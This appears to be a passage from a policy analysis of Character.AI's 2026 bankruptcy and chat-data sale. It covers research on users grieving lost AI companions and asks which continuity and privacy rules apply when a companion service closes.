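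By August 2026 Character.ai was losing $8–9 million a month. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12 under a US law that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts or its sale. It cited high costs and legal and regulatory pressure, including from families who had sued it over the deaths of children who used its chatbots. But Koebler reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems (*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026).

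In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform would stay open for the time being but would be "wound down" if no suitable buyer appeared. It told subscribers only that it "intended" to warn them before any change to paid features. Users could download their data or delete their accounts.

The dispute that followed was mostly about privacy. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that people talked with the same characters for weeks or months while the company stored every exchange. In late November, attorneys general objected to a sale that would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. (This figure exceeds the number of monthly users because some accounts may be dormant.) According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General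 Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms would have let a buyer ignore the existing privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the data. In some of the chats, users discussed self-harm and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists or doctors.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner of the early December auction, with a bid of over $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court had scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

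Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer and said the chats had to move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and conversations. This argument has some merit, because a rule against any transfer of chats would protect users' secrets but end the relationships those chats record, even if the app survived. Asking each user before moving their chats would allow both privacy and continuity, but users who no longer read the company's emails would lose their characters and conversations by default.

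In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to go further and pause the sale of the data and models until it knew whether the company had trained the models on data it had no right to use. The Federal Trade Commission has made other companies destroy models built on unlawfully collected data, including data from children. Character.AI told the court that it lacked the cash for a much longer process. At $8–9 million a month, a two-month delay would have cost $16–18 million, more than half the winning bid, and might have closed the service before anyone finished checking the training data.

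### How users react to losing a companion

Two earlier cases at other companies give some idea of how users would react if Character.AI closed. Its bankruptcy doesn't show this, because the service was still running in early December.

In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues found in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that users tended to feel their companion had lost its identity. This feeling was associated with mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. In further studies, users of companion apps said they felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of other products they used.

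Later that year a smaller app, Soulmate, shut down completely. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users around that time for *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Their reactions ranged from indifference to the kind of grief people feel over losing a person, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

The samples probably lean towards attached users, because someone who doesn't care about an app is unlikely to fill in a survey about losing it. Neither study measured lasting harm to health, which is not the same as mourning. Still, if only 1% of Character.AI's monthly users grieved seriously, that would be 120,000 people.

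Users can also become attached to general-purpose chatbots, as they do to companion apps. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that they missed the old model's personality, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. A newer and more capable model was usually a good substitute for a company that used GPT-4o to sort invoices, but often not for someone who had confided in GPT-4o every evening for a year.

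Deployers mostly need a task done, and another model may do it equally well after some testing. But companion app users want a particular character, with its manner and its memory of them. There are dozens of rival apps, but as with Silicon Valley Bank, the number of competitors is a poor guide to how hard it is to leave. Downloading the chat history helps only a little, because a different model will answer differently even with the same history.

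Companion services are still not critical in the sense that financial or cybersecurity regulators use, because shutting one down does not stop payments or close hospital wards. There is also a serious argument against requiring them to keep operating. The lawsuits alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed children, and the company later stopped open-ended chats for under-18s. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the change was announced on October 29, 2025, to take effect by November 25. If a service is harming some users, their attachment to it justifies ending it carefully, with warning and access to help, but does not justify keeping it open.

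### Who had a duty to plan for the loss

Existing rules on continuity mostly follow the functions that regulators call critical. Few of them applied to any of these events.

| Rule | What it requires | Anthropic's withdrawal | Character.AI's bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms need a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function | Applied to firms that used the models for such functions | Did not apply |
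| British oversight of critical suppliers to finance | Designated suppliers must test whether they can keep services running | No supplier was designated until July | Did not apply |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers must report critical safety incidents | No duty to keep a model available | No duty to keep a service available |
| California's companion chatbot law (2025) | Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors to take breaks | Did not apply | Applied, but sets no notice period for closing |
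| US bankruptcy law | Limits some sales of personal data | Did not apply | Applied to the data, not to the service |

Requiring Anthropic to give notice would have achieved nothing in June, because the government demanded immediate action. Only the deployers could have prepared, by keeping an older model, a rival's model or trained staff ready. DORA is right to put its duty on deployers for such a case, but a plan to change suppliers that takes months doesn't help on the first day, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

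Character.AI's users couldn't prepare in the same way, and no rule provided a deployer to prepare for them. Bankruptcy law offered some protection for their data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that if a company's privacy policy forbids a transfer, the court can approve it only after an independent ombudsman advises it on what consumers could lose. Character.AI argued that its policy allowed the sale. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but Jones lists one as appointed on November 18.

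That ombudsman deals with privacy. When a hospital or other health care business goes bankrupt in the United States, the court normally also has an ombudsman appointed to monitor patients' care and represent their interests. A companion app would probably not qualify as a health care business, even if it had a character called "therapist", so nobody was responsible for examining how a sudden closure would affect its most attached users.

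A duty to give 60 days' notice and keep the service running in the meantime would fill part of this gap, but someone would have to pay for it. At Character.AI's rate of losses, the 60 days would cost about as much as the delay the company said it couldn't afford, though closing the app to new users would save some computing. A bankrupt company can't be made to pay, so the law could require companion services to set aside money while they are solvent, in an amount based on their number of active users. That might be a heavy cost for a company like Company E, which has 100 employees and 15 million users.

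The sale also excludes the accounts of users under 18, who are among the people with most reason to need a fully planned, careful shutdown. This protects their chats from the buyer, but the announcement gives no closing date for those accounts and doesn't mention any help for the young people who use them.
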